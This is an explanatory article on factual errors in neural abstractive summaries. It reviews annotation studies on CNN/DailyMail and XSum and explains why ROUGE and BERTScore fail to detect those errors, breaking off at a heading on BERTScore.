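# Factual errors in machine-written summaries and why reference-based metrics miss them

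## Summarizing systems and how their output is scored

Automatic summarization is the task of shortening a document by computer while keeping its most important information. Since the mid-2010s, neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, have taken over much of this work. Their summaries are fluent, but some contain statements that the source document contradicts or does not support. Researchers call these errors factual inconsistencies.

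In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) report a check of 200 machine-written summaries, 60 of which contained factual errors. One example summarizes a news article about Brady Olson, a teacher at North Thurston High School, who tackled a 16-year-old student after the student had started shooting. According to the summary, Olson "opened fire on Monday morning". Every word of that false sentence also occurs in the article. The article's phrasing probably contributed to the error, since its sentence about the heroic teacher ends with "after he opened fire", and the summarizing system attached the verb to the wrong person. The next sentence of the summary describes a boy firing at the ceiling, which does not fit with the sentence about Olson.

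The usual way to score a machine-written summary is to have a program calculate how closely it resembles a reference summary, which a person wrote for the same source. The program does not use the source itself. Scores of this kind are called reference-based metrics, and the two most common are ROUGE and BERTScore.

### Extractive and abstractive summarizers

An extractive summarizer picks passages from the source, usually whole sentences, and joins them together. An abstractive summarizer writes new sentences and may use words that the source does not contain. See, Liu and Manning (2017) point out in *Get To The Point* that extraction is easier because copying large chunks of text secures a basic level of grammar and accuracy, but only abstractive systems can paraphrase and generalize. Factual inconsistency is therefore mainly a problem of abstractive systems. Cao (2021), in *A Survey on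 Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency*, considers consistency mostly assured in extractive summaries.

The neural abstractive summarizers of the 2010s learned by imitating reference summaries one word at a time. In the system of See and colleagues, a network first reads the article and then, at each step of the summary, assigns a probability to every word it could write next. During training the correct answer is the next word of the reference summary. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

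loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(wₜ)

where T is the number of words in the reference summary and P(wₜ) is the probability that the network gave to the reference's word at step t. The loss is small when the network finds the reference's words likely. No term in the formula compares the finished sentence with the article, and Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, note that this kind of training does not necessarily reward a model for staying true to its source.

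In training, the network also receives the reference's preceding words at each step, but in use it has only the words it has already produced, so an early mistake becomes part of the context for everything after it. One news article described Nigeria's newly elected president as confident of thwarting criminals and others behind the country's instability. A baseline network trained by See and colleagues produced a summary in which he was confident of being able to "destabilize nigeria's economy". Their own design could also copy words directly from the article, which helped with names and rare words.

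Later systems took language models already trained on large amounts of general text and fine-tuned them on article-summary pairs. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) observed in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* that these systems still took on the style of the references. Their study compared such systems with GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, which received only the article and the instruction "Summarize the above article in N sentences." GPT-3 kept to the requested length 98% of the time. Prompting like this is now the usual way to get a summary. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) tested models using instructions without worked examples, though it still scored the results with ROUGE. Current models' summaries are predominantly abstractive, which makes word-overlap scores a poor fit, according to *LLM-ReSum* (2026).

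### The two news datasets

Training by imitation requires hundreds of thousands of articles with summaries, which researchers found on news websites. The CNN/DailyMail dataset comes from the sites of the American broadcaster CNN and the British newspaper the Daily Mail, which publish short bullet points, or highlights, with their stories. An earlier project had turned these highlights into fill-in-the-blank questions. In *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) put each story's highlights back in their original order and treated them as its summary. The resulting dataset has 286,817 pairs for training, 13,368 for tuning and 11,487 for testing. Training articles average 766 words, and their summaries average 53 words in three or four sentences.

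Nobody edited the CNN/DailyMail collection by hand, and Kryściński and colleagues found stray links, placeholder text and similar noise in about 4% of the test examples. One reference summary about the footballer Michael Carrick ends with a teaser for a story on his team's Christmas party. The collection also favors copying, because news stories put the important things first. When readers marked the most important sentences in 100 of the articles, nearly 60% of their choices fell in the first third of the text.

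*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum (short for "extreme summarization"), a dataset designed so that copying from the source would fail. BBC articles often open with a sentence that summarizes the story, typically written by the article's author. XSum uses this sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source. It contains 226,711 articles from 2010 to 2017, with an average of 431 words per article and 23 per reference summary.

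XSum's references differ much more in wording from their articles than CNN's or the Daily Mail's do. About 36% of the distinct words in XSum's references don't appear in the article, compared with 17% for both CNN and the Daily Mail. For pairs of adjacent words, the figure is 83% for XSum and about 54% for the other two. In one XSum example, the reference reports the deaths of "a man and a child" after "a light aircraft" landed on a beach in Portugal. The article describes a middle-aged man, a young girl and a small recreational plane on a beach south-west of Lisbon. A summarizer has to match these different descriptions to the same people and aircraft.

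Cutting off the first sentence often removes facts from the article that remain in the reference, because a journalist who gives a year or a full name in the opening line need not repeat it later. A model trained on thousands of such pairs learns to write details that are not in the source. The truncation also leaves the model badly prepared for complete articles. When Goyal and colleagues gave full BBC stories to a system trained on XSum, about 30% of its outputs were of very low quality, including one that consisted of the words "All images" and the name of a school campus.

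### Faithful and factual summaries

A summary can contain claims that its source doesn't support but that are still true, so researchers distinguish faithfulness from factuality. A summary is faithful if the source fully supports it. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source count as supported. A summary is factual if it is true, whether or not the source contains the information.

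Maynez and colleagues illustrate the difference with an XSum article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservative Party had just chosen as its candidate for mayor of London. They ran several summarizers on the article, and one produced the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan as the likely Labour rival and discusses the office of mayor, but it never describes him as having held that office. This is an intrinsic error, one that misrepresents or wrongly combines information in the source. The sentence about the teacher who opened fire is another example.

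A different summarizer called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith". The name Nigel is false and appears nowhere in the article, which makes it an extrinsic addition, meaning content not found in the source. Another summarizer placed the election in 2016. The article does not give the year either, but it is correct, and the BBC's own opening sentence included it. The year is therefore factual but not faithful to the article. Researchers usually call unsupported content hallucination, whether it is true or false.

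The boundaries between the categories are not always clear. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States but never connects them. By their definition, a journalist who then writes "President Obama" has committed an intrinsic hallucination, because the phrase combines two things in the text that the text itself does not connect, although most editors would accept it.

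People disagree about whether it is a fault for a summary to add true details that aren't in the source. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they make the summary better, because people who write summaries also draw on what they know. A good sports report, for example, reflects an understanding of the game. The stricter view is that a summary stands in for its source, so readers will assume that the source contains every detail in it. The stricter standard is also easier to apply, because a checker can judge faithfulness by reading only the source. To judge factuality, the annotators in Maynez and colleagues' study had to use Wikipedia and Google Search.

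### ROUGE

ROUGE, the Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, was introduced in 2004, before neural summarizers existed, to reduce the human work of grading summaries. At the Document Understanding Conferences, research groups ran their summarizers on the same news stories, and people graded the output. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple evaluation on that scale would take more than 3,000 hours of human work. The judges' main grade was for content coverage, which is how much of a human-written summary's content also appeared in the machine's summary. ROUGE estimates coverage by counting the words the two summaries share.

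The basic unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. For either one:

- recall = n-grams that both summaries share ÷ n-grams in the reference summary
- precision = n-grams that both summaries share ÷ n-grams in the machine summary
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ROUGE-L replaces the n-grams with the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Recall is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the reference, precision is its length divided by the number of words in the machine summary, and F1 follows as before. (For summaries of several sentences, the calculation pools the matches for each reference sentence.)

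Lin scores some four-word sentences against the reference "police killed the gunman". Because all the sentences have the same length, each one's precision, recall and F1 are equal.

| Sentence to score | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| the gunman kill police | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| the gunman police killed | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The first two sentences report opposite events, but ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 give them the same score. ROUGE-L scores them differently because it considers word order across the whole sentence. All three versions require exact matches, so "kill" does not match "killed" unless the user first reduces words to their stems.

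The 2004 conference scored summaries on recall alone, which was reasonable as long as every system had to write to a fixed length. Without a limit, recall favors long summaries, because more words give more chances of a match. Nallapati and colleagues cited this bias as their reason for reporting F1, whose precision term penalizes padding. F1 has since become the usual score to report, generally multiplied by 100.

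On CNN/DailyMail, the full system of See and colleagues scored 39.5 on ROUGE-1, 17.3 on ROUGE-2 and 36.4 on ROUGE-L. Taking the first three sentences of each article scored slightly higher on all three measures. This approach does poorly on XSum, where Narayan and colleagues found that the first sentence remaining in the article scores only 16.3 on ROUGE-1.

### BERTScore

Exact matching penalizes paraphrase. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". Older overlap metrics from machine translation score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars", because it shares more words with the reference. BERTScore instead compares numerical approximations of meaning.

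It relies on BERT, a language model that turns each word of a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so that "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans. (BERT often splits rare words into pieces, and each piece gets its own vector.) The calculation then measures how similar every word in one text is to every word in the other, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Each word is paired with its most similar counterpart, and the score averages over these best matches:

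- recall = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)
- precision = (1/k) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here x₁ to xₘ are the vectors of the m words in the reference, and y₁ to yₖ are the vectors of the k words in the machine's text. F1 combines precision and recall as in ROUGE. An optional weighting makes rare words count for more.

Raw BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest rescaling them so that randomly paired sentences score zero on average, which makes the numbers easier to read without changing how systems rank. They tested the metric on machine translation and image captions, not on summaries, but summarization researchers adopted it anyway. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed recent papers from three language-technology conferences and found that 79% of those on summarization used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore.

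### Correlation and balanced accuracy

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human grades for the same summaries. A correlation coefficient expresses the agreement as a number from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 means no relation and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line. Rank correlations, such as Spearman's and Kendall's, use only the order. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's applied to ranks instead of raw scores. Kendall's is the share of summary pairs that the metric and the humans put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If people rank four summaries A, B, C, D and a metric ranks them B, A, C, D, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so Kendall's coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's is 0.80. Maynez and colleagues call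 a Spearman value below 0.20 very weak, 0.20 to 0.39 weak and 0.40 to 0.59 moderate.

Lin averaged each system's scores over all its summaries, then correlated those averages with the judges' average coverage grades. For 100-word summaries of single articles, ROUGE-2 reached a Pearson correlation of 0.84 on the 2001 data and 0.99 on the 2002 data. These correlations are high, but they measure agreement about the coverage of whole systems. Averaging over hundreds of summaries smooths out individual mistakes, so a metric can rank systems well and still be little help in finding the one summary that wrongly identifies a teacher as a gunman.

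Other methods use a detector, which compares each summary with its source and classifies it as faithful or unfaithful. Plain accuracy, the share of summaries classified correctly, is misleading here if most summaries are faithful. If 90 out of 100 summaries are faithful, a detector that labels them all faithful is right 90% of the time but catches no errors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. The detector that labels everything faithful scores (100% + 0%)/2, or 50%, the same as random guessing. A detector that passes 81 of the 90 faithful summaries and catches 6 of the 10 unfaithful ones has a lower plain accuracy, 87%, but a higher balanced accuracy, 75%.

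## How often human readers find errors in summaries

Researchers test metrics and detectors against labels from annotation studies, in which people read a summary next to its source and mark what the source does not support. The studies that established the problem appeared between 2017 and 2021 and examined systems from 2020 or earlier. Large language models have long since replaced those systems, so the error rates in these studies do not apply to current models.

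### The first counts

The first widely cited error rate, about 30%, comes from *Faithful to the Original* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2017). That study involved shortening the opening sentence of a news story to a headline of about eight words, a much smaller task than summarizing an article. Cao, Wei and colleagues read the headlines that a standard neural network had written for 100 random test sentences. They judged 68 headlines faithful and 27 fake, and found 5 too incomplete to judge.

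One source sentence reported a delay in the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims after the UN refugee agency pulled out of a joint scheme to return refugees to northwest Bosnia. In the network's headline, the Muslims are "postponed" and the agency pulls out of Bosnia. Both errors occurred because the network tended to treat the words nearest to a verb as the verb's subject and object. The headline still scored 0.57 on ROUGE-1, well above the network's average of 0.34.

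Later papers often left out the context. For example, *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) cites the headline study for the statement that about 30% of summaries have factual inconsistencies.

Kryściński and colleagues also found errors in 30% of the summaries they checked (60 of 200), but these were summaries of whole CNN/DailyMail articles. They looked only for factual errors and ignored clumsy writing. They thought that readers could rationalize some of the errors, but that many could have severe consequences if they reached the public. The summaries came from randomly chosen abstractive systems, so the 30% is an average that could hide large differences between systems.

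Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, compared the summaries that three systems had written for the same 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Nine paid online workers labeled each sentence correct, incorrect or unclear, with the full article beside it. A sentence was incorrect if it contradicted the article or added information that the article didn't contain. A statistical model merged the nine labels, giving more weight to reliable workers, and a single incorrect sentence made the whole summary incorrect. The copying system of See and colleagues had errors in 8% of its summaries. The other two systems, which paraphrased more, had errors in 25% and 26%.

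One summary contained the line "prince george is due to give birth to her second child". In the article, the duchess was due to give birth, which would make George an older brother. Another summary stated that a federal judge had approved new training materials for the New York police, but the article only described what would happen if a judge approved them.

Falke and colleagues settled on nine workers after a trial. Two members of their lab labeled 50 summaries, 14 online workers labeled the same sentences, and the researchers measured how well the merged labels of one worker, two workers and so on matched the lab's. The usual measure for this is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

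kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two readers who each call 90% of summaries faithful at random will agree 82% of the time, so 82% agreement would give them a kappa of 0, while perfect agreement would give them 1. In the trial, kappa stopped rising at nine workers, when it reached 0.74. In another test, crowd workers compared a correct and an incorrect summary of the same source sentence and preferred the incorrect one in 16% of the 373 pairs.

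### Unsupported content in XSum summaries

Maynez and colleagues drew 500 random articles from XSum's test set and collected four machine-written summaries and the reference summary for each. They left out a fifth system, a fine-tuned early GPT model, because it scored poorly on ROUGE and BERTScore. Three annotators, who had practiced in two pilot rounds, checked all 2,500 summaries. They marked every passage that the article did not support and classified it as intrinsic or extrinsic, with strict instructions to ignore the summary's general quality. A summary counted as unfaithful only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common.

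In a second round, three annotators checked whether the unfaithful machine summaries were nevertheless true. The last column of the table includes the faithful summaries and the unfaithful ones that all three considered true. All figures are percentages of 500 summaries.

| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic addition | Either | Faithful | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
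| Pointer-generator (See and colleagues' copying network) | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional network (Narayan and colleagues) | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| Transformer starting from BERT | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| BBC journalists (references) | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 23.1 | not checked |

(The Transformer is the type of network on which today's language models also rely.)

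Every system added or distorted something in more than seven out of ten summaries. The references did no better, at 76.9%, because of how XSum was built. Machines and journalists differed in their intrinsic errors, which occurred in 16.9% to 19.9% of the machine summaries but only 7.4% of the references. A journalist's "error" of this kind may be harmless, as in the "President Obama" example. Maynez and colleagues attribute the machines' intrinsic errors to a lack of document-level understanding and inference.

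The pointer-generator network, which can copy words from the article, made the fewest extrinsic additions (information not in the article) but the most intrinsic errors (misstatements of what the article says). Copying helped limit additions, but copied words can still be combined into false statements.

Most of the unsupported content in the machine-written summaries was also false. Maynez and colleagues assumed the reference summaries were true and did not check them. The BERT-based system did best, with 7.8% of its summaries unfaithful but true, compared with 2.6% to 5.4% for the others. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of its hallucinations were erroneous. Their table implies about 89%, because 7.8% is slightly more than a tenth of the 73.1% of its summaries that contained hallucinations. The test was also strict, since a summary failed if it contained one false detail among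 several true additions, or if one of the three annotators disagreed with the others.

Annotators agreed more closely on what was true (kappa 0.88 to 0.91) than on which words were unsupported (0.67 to 0.73). One likely reason is that readers differ in how much they infer from an article.

### Types of error

A developer can't tell from the label "intrinsic" what went wrong in a sentence, so Pagnoni and colleagues classified errors by which part of a sentence, or which link between sentences, was wrong. In their dataset, FRANK, five systems each summarized 250 CNN/DailyMail articles and four systems each summarized 250 XSum articles, for a total of 2,250 summaries.

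Three crowd workers read each sentence within its summary. They first decided whether it was factual and, if it wasn't, chose one or more types of error. Only workers who scored at least 85% on a qualification test could take part, and the researchers inserted deliberately corrupted sentences to catch careless ones. A sentence counts as wrong if a majority of its workers found an error, and a summary counts as wrong if it has at least one wrong sentence.

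The examples below are all faulty summaries of the same short text. In that text, the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, after an outbreak in 2014. Scientists had to sequence Ebola's DNA, then identify possible vaccines, then show successful clinical trials. They thought a COVID-19 vaccine was unlikely to be ready in the year the text was written, although trials had begun. For each error type, the last two columns show its lowest and highest share of any one system's errors.

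| Type of error | Example | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate: wrong action or relation | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." | 4–11% | 10–16% |
| Entity: wrong person or thing | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." | 25–56% | 24–32% |
| Circumstance: wrong time, place or manner | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." | 0–13% | 11–23% |
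| Coreference: pronoun that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing | A sentence begins "They say", but the summary has not mentioned any scientists. | 15–39% | 0–1% |
| Discourse link: wrong order or cause | Scientists have to show successful trials and then sequence the virus's DNA. | 0–9% | 0–1% |
| Out of article: information not in the source | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." | 4–17% | 34–45% |
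| Grammar: too garbled to have a clear meaning | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." | 10–24% | 1–13% |

A system's figures can add up to more than 100% because one sentence may have several errors. About 1% of errors did not fit any of the types.

Overall, 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries contained an error. On CNN/DailyMail, the most common types were entity and coreference errors. XSum summaries are one sentence long, so errors between sentences are rare, and out-of-article errors were the most common type for all four systems. In *FRSUM* (2022), two professional annotators applied the FRANK error types to 100 random examples from each dataset and again found many out-of-article errors on XSum. The paper attributes these to the reference summaries, which contain many errors of the same type.

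Pretraining on general text reduced some types of error more than others. On CNN/DailyMail, an older network without pretraining made errors in about 75% of its summaries, while BERTSum and BART, which start from pretrained language models, made errors in roughly a quarter of theirs. Most of the improvement was in errors within a single sentence. Coreference errors made up 23% of the remaining errors for BERTSum and 33% for BART.

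Annotators often overlook coreference errors. When two of three annotators marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third marked no error at all in about 70% of cases. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that someone who has just read the article already knows who a pronoun such as "they" refers to, and so doesn't notice that the summary never introduces those people.

### Why the counts differ

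Error rates vary greatly by dataset. In FRANK, the pointer-generator network had errors in about 26% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries and 97% of its XSum summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, the network learned to copy long stretches of text, often entire sentences, while training on XSum's references rewards new wording and unsupported detail. *FEQA* (2020) also reports that machine-written sentences contain factual errors more often when they overlap less with their source. Similarly, Falke and colleagues found that the two systems that paraphrased more made about three times as many errors as the one that mostly copied. Summary length did not explain this difference, because those two systems wrote the longest and the shortest summaries.

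The choice of dataset does not explain every gap between studies. On CNN/DailyMail, the pointer-generator network had an error rate of 8% in Falke and colleagues' study and about 26% in FRANK. The rates for Bottom-Up, a system that first selects phrases from the article, were 25% and about 62%. Different definitions of an error probably explain part of the gap. FRANK counts unclear pronouns and grammar so bad that the sentence is meaningless, and these were two of the three most common error types for the pointer-generator network. Falke and colleagues asked only whether a sentence was correct given the information in the article. They also used nine workers per sentence and a different method of merging the labels.

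The effect of the agreement rule is easiest to see on XSum, because FRANK reused system outputs from Maynez and colleagues' study. The BERT-based system has an error rate of 73% if all three annotators must mark the same word, as Maynez and colleagues required, and 84% under FRANK's majority rule. For the Transformer without pretraining, the rates are 79% and 97%. The earlier study has a similar gap. Of the 2,000 machine summaries, 1,869 (93%) contained at least one marked passage and so went to the truth check, but only 77% were unfaithful by the unanimous rule. It appears that in about one summary out of six, some annotators saw a problem but the three did not agree on it.

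In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) merged nine annotated datasets and found 100 summaries that were labelled faithful in one dataset and unfaithful in another. For 98 of these, the conflicting labels came from FRANK and from the annotations by Maynez and colleagues. Tang and colleagues reread the summaries and chose the labels themselves. Agreement between annotators (kappa) ranged from 0.34 to 0.81 within the datasets that reported it.

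Error rates also depend on whether annotators judge whole summaries or single sentences. If one bad sentence makes a whole summary count as wrong, longer summaries will be wrong more often. Suppose each sentence has a 10% chance of containing an error, independently of the others. A one-sentence summary will then be wrong 10% of the time, and a three-sentence summary 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the time. XSum has higher error rates than CNN/DailyMail even though its summaries are shorter, so the gap per sentence is larger than the gap per summary.

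Counting unsupported words instead of summaries can also change which of two systems ranks better. The pointer-generator added extrinsic content to slightly fewer of its XSum summaries than the BERT-based system did (63.3% against 64.1%). But its unsupported passages were longer, and the three annotators together marked 12,075 words of extrinsic content in its summaries, compared with 9,302 in the BERT-based system's.

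Asking people for a single verdict on a whole summary tends to lower the error count, because they let some errors pass. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models judge every sentence in four collections of human-labeled summaries. In 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had labeled faithful, depending on the collection, every model flagged at least one sentence, not necessarily the same one. An annotator then checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and found that 61 were unfaithful.

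Zhang, Feng and Zhou infer that annotators often approve a summary when most of its sentences are right. The pattern was clear in two of the collections and weaker in the other two, one of which consists of CNN/DailyMail summaries. Some of the errors were leftover website text rather than misstatements. Still, the result supports the decision by Pagnoni and colleagues to label individual sentences. In a pilot study, they had found that annotators agreed less when rating whole summaries.

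Researchers who reuse these datasets usually reduce the labels to faithful or unfaithful, which can change the counts again. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) describes the usual conversions, such as counting only a 5 as correct in SummEval, whose annotators rated summaries from 1 to 5. *QAFactEval* (2021) reports that many more summaries in another dataset, Polytope, were labelled consistent once omissions, among other things, no longer counted as factual errors.

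Merged collections also give the oldest systems a lot of weight. In Tang and colleagues' collection, nearly three quarters of the CNN/DailyMail summaries come from systems older than the Transformer. Those systems made obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves, that later systems make less often.

### The dispute over true additions

All of these counts depend on whether a true statement is an error if the source doesn't contain it. Falke and colleagues treat it as one because they hold that a source should entail everything in its summary. Pagnoni and colleagues also treat the article as the "world" against which annotators judge a summary, so a statement from outside the article is wrong by definition. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, a 2021 survey by Huang, Feng and colleagues, likewise classifies anything the source neither supports nor contradicts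 as an extrinsic error.

In the survey's example, an article reports a magnitude-4.8 earthquake in Italy with no immediate reports of injuries, but a summary describes the earthquake as "killing at least seven people and injuring more than 100". That addition is clearly an error. The disagreement is about additions that are true but don't appear in the article. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives an example in which an article about asylum seekers refers only to "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". His title and first name are correct, and they help readers who don't know who he is. Cao, Dong and Cheung argue that such additions can improve a summary, as do Maynez and colleagues.

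To see how common errors are, Cao, Dong and Cheung had five people check 800 summaries that BART had written for XSum articles. The annotators examined all 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in the summaries and looked up online any that the article did not support.

| Result | Details | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| True addition | 441 | 15.5% |
| False or unverifiable addition | 421 | 14.8% |
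| Intrinsic error | 55 | 1.9% |

Cao, Dong and Cheung found that just over half of the additions were true. For Maynez and colleagues' best system, only about one in ten unfaithful summaries passed the truth check, but the two studies measured different things. Cao, Dong and Cheung judged each detail separately, so a correct first name counted as a true addition even if the date next to it was wrong. They also checked only names, numbers and similar details, so they would not have counted an invented action. BART is a newer system too, and may have learned more facts.

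The same figures can support the stricter view. About half of BART's additions were false, and a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell which ones. A person's title that was correct in the training data may also be out of date when a new article appears. The lenient view is more persuasive when the reader wants to understand an event and someone has checked the additions.

The disagreement continues in later research because Maynez and colleagues labeled their data for both faithfulness and truth. *QAFactEval* uses only the labels for consistency with the source, which leaves fewer examples than an earlier benchmark drew from the same data. FaithBench, a more recent dataset, labels harmless additions separately.

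The effect of accepting true additions depends on the system. It raises the share of acceptable summaries from Maynez and colleagues' best system only from 26.9% to 34.7%. For BART, it cuts the error rate roughly in half, from 32% of details (917 of 2,838) to 17% (476).

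## Why comparison with a reference misses factual errors

A reference-based metric can give a false summary a nearly perfect score and a true summary a score of zero. Suppose the reference summary is "The teacher stopped the gunman at the school on Monday". A summary that swaps the teacher and the gunman is false, but it contains all the same words as the reference. Another summary might share no words with the reference because it describes the event differently, even though the source could fully support it.

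| Machine summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gunman stopped the teacher at the school on Monday | 10/10 = 1.0 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| A member of staff tackled an armed student in class | 0/10 = 0 | 0/9 = 0 | 0/10 = 0 |

All three sentences have ten words, so recall, precision and F1 are equal. The false sentence uses the same words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is perfect. For ROUGE-2, the reference has nine pairs of adjacent words, and the swap breaks up only two of them, "teacher stopped" and "gunman at". The other seven still match, including "the teacher" and "the gunman", because ROUGE-2 ignores where in the sentence a pair occurs. For ROUGE-L, the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both sentences is "the", "stopped", "the", "at", "the", "school", "on", "Monday", which is eight of the ten words. The paraphrase shares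 no words with the reference.

### The London mayoral example

The effect also occurs in real summaries, though it is less extreme. The reference summary for the BBC article *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate* is the article's first sentence, which reads "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives", followed by "it has been announced". Maynez and colleagues give the ROUGE scores of five systems' summaries of this article. The last column shows each system's average over 500 articles, and all scores are F1 multiplied by 100.

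| System | Error in its summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" has already been elected mayor | 45.7 | 6.1 | 28.6 | 30.0 |
| Convolutional network | Goldsmith is a former mayoral candidate | 50.0 | 26.7 | 37.5 | 30.9 |
| Transformer without pretraining | Sadiq Khan is a former mayor | 35.3 | 12.5 | 23.5 | 32.3 |
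| Fine-tuned GPT | "Zac Goldwin" wants to be Labour's candidate | 42.4 | 25.8 | 36.4 | 21.8 |
| Transformer starting from BERT | None | 66.7 | 40.0 | 51.9 | 38.4 |

The accurate summary gets the highest scores, but the pointer-generator's summary still has a ROUGE-1 score of 45.7, even though it gets the candidate's first name, his party and the state of the race wrong. That score is far above the pointer-generator's average and also above the best system's average.

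The score is an F1, which equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The reference has 16 words and the summary has 19. Once the program has reduced words to their stems, eight of them match: "Goldsmith", "has", "been", "the", "London", "Conservative", "mayor" (which matches "mayoral") and "elected" (which matches "election"). The score is therefore 2 × 8 ÷ 35, or 0.457. "Elected" is the summary's most serious error, yet it raises the score. ROUGE-2 is much lower because "has been" is the only pair of adjacent words that matches.

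### Four causes

One cause is that ROUGE compares a summary only with the reference, which is too short to include most of the source's facts. Suppose one summary adds that the teacher was unharmed and another adds that he was wounded. If the reference mentions neither, each summary has one unmatched word, and ROUGE lowers both scores by the same amount, even though at most one of the claims can be true.

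Comparison with a reference also misses errors because a single wrong word lowers the score only slightly, however much it changes the meaning. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) point out in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* that n-gram metrics weight all parts of a text equally. They give the example of "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and the same sentence with "not" after "am". With one as the reference for the other, ROUGE-1 is 0.93 and ROUGE-2 is 0.77.

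Factual errors often involve only a few words. *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* (Zhu, Hinthorn and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that corrects errors in finished summaries. The program changed 48.3% of the Bottom-Up system's CNN/DailyMail summaries. In 94.4% of the changed summaries, it put in three or fewer new words, while the average summary had about 48 words. One summary listed Valerie Braham among the 17 people killed in terror attacks in Paris. She was a victim's widow, and the program corrected the sentence by changing "Valerie" to "Philippe".

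The corrections had little effect on ROUGE. Changing three words in 48 can move ROUGE-1 by about six points at most, and only if the reference contains the right words. Bottom-Up also scored 0.69 points higher on ROUGE-1 than Zhu and colleagues' summarizer, even though human readers found many factual errors in its summaries.

Accurate summaries can also differ widely from the reference, because people who summarize the same article choose different words and often different facts. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, scored the original highlights of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles against ten other human-written summaries of each. The highlights averaged only 0.286 on ROUGE-L, whereas See and colleagues' network had scored 0.364 against highlights like these. These results show that a low ROUGE score is weak evidence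 of an error, though not that the network writes better than people do, since the two figures use different references.

Harmless rewriting can lower scores too. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite summaries of scientific papers as longer prose without adding information. ROUGE and BERTScore fell steadily as the text got longer.

Finally, the reference may contain unsupported content. Maynez and colleagues found such content in 76.9% of the XSum references they studied. A summary that makes the same unsupported statement as its reference gets credit for it. If the one accurate summary in the London example had included "2016", which is in the reference but not in the article, its ROUGE-1 score would have risen from 66.7 to 71.4 and its ROUGE-2 from 40.0 to 53.8. ROUGE would reward a false detail in the same way if the reference contained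 it.

### What BERTScore changes

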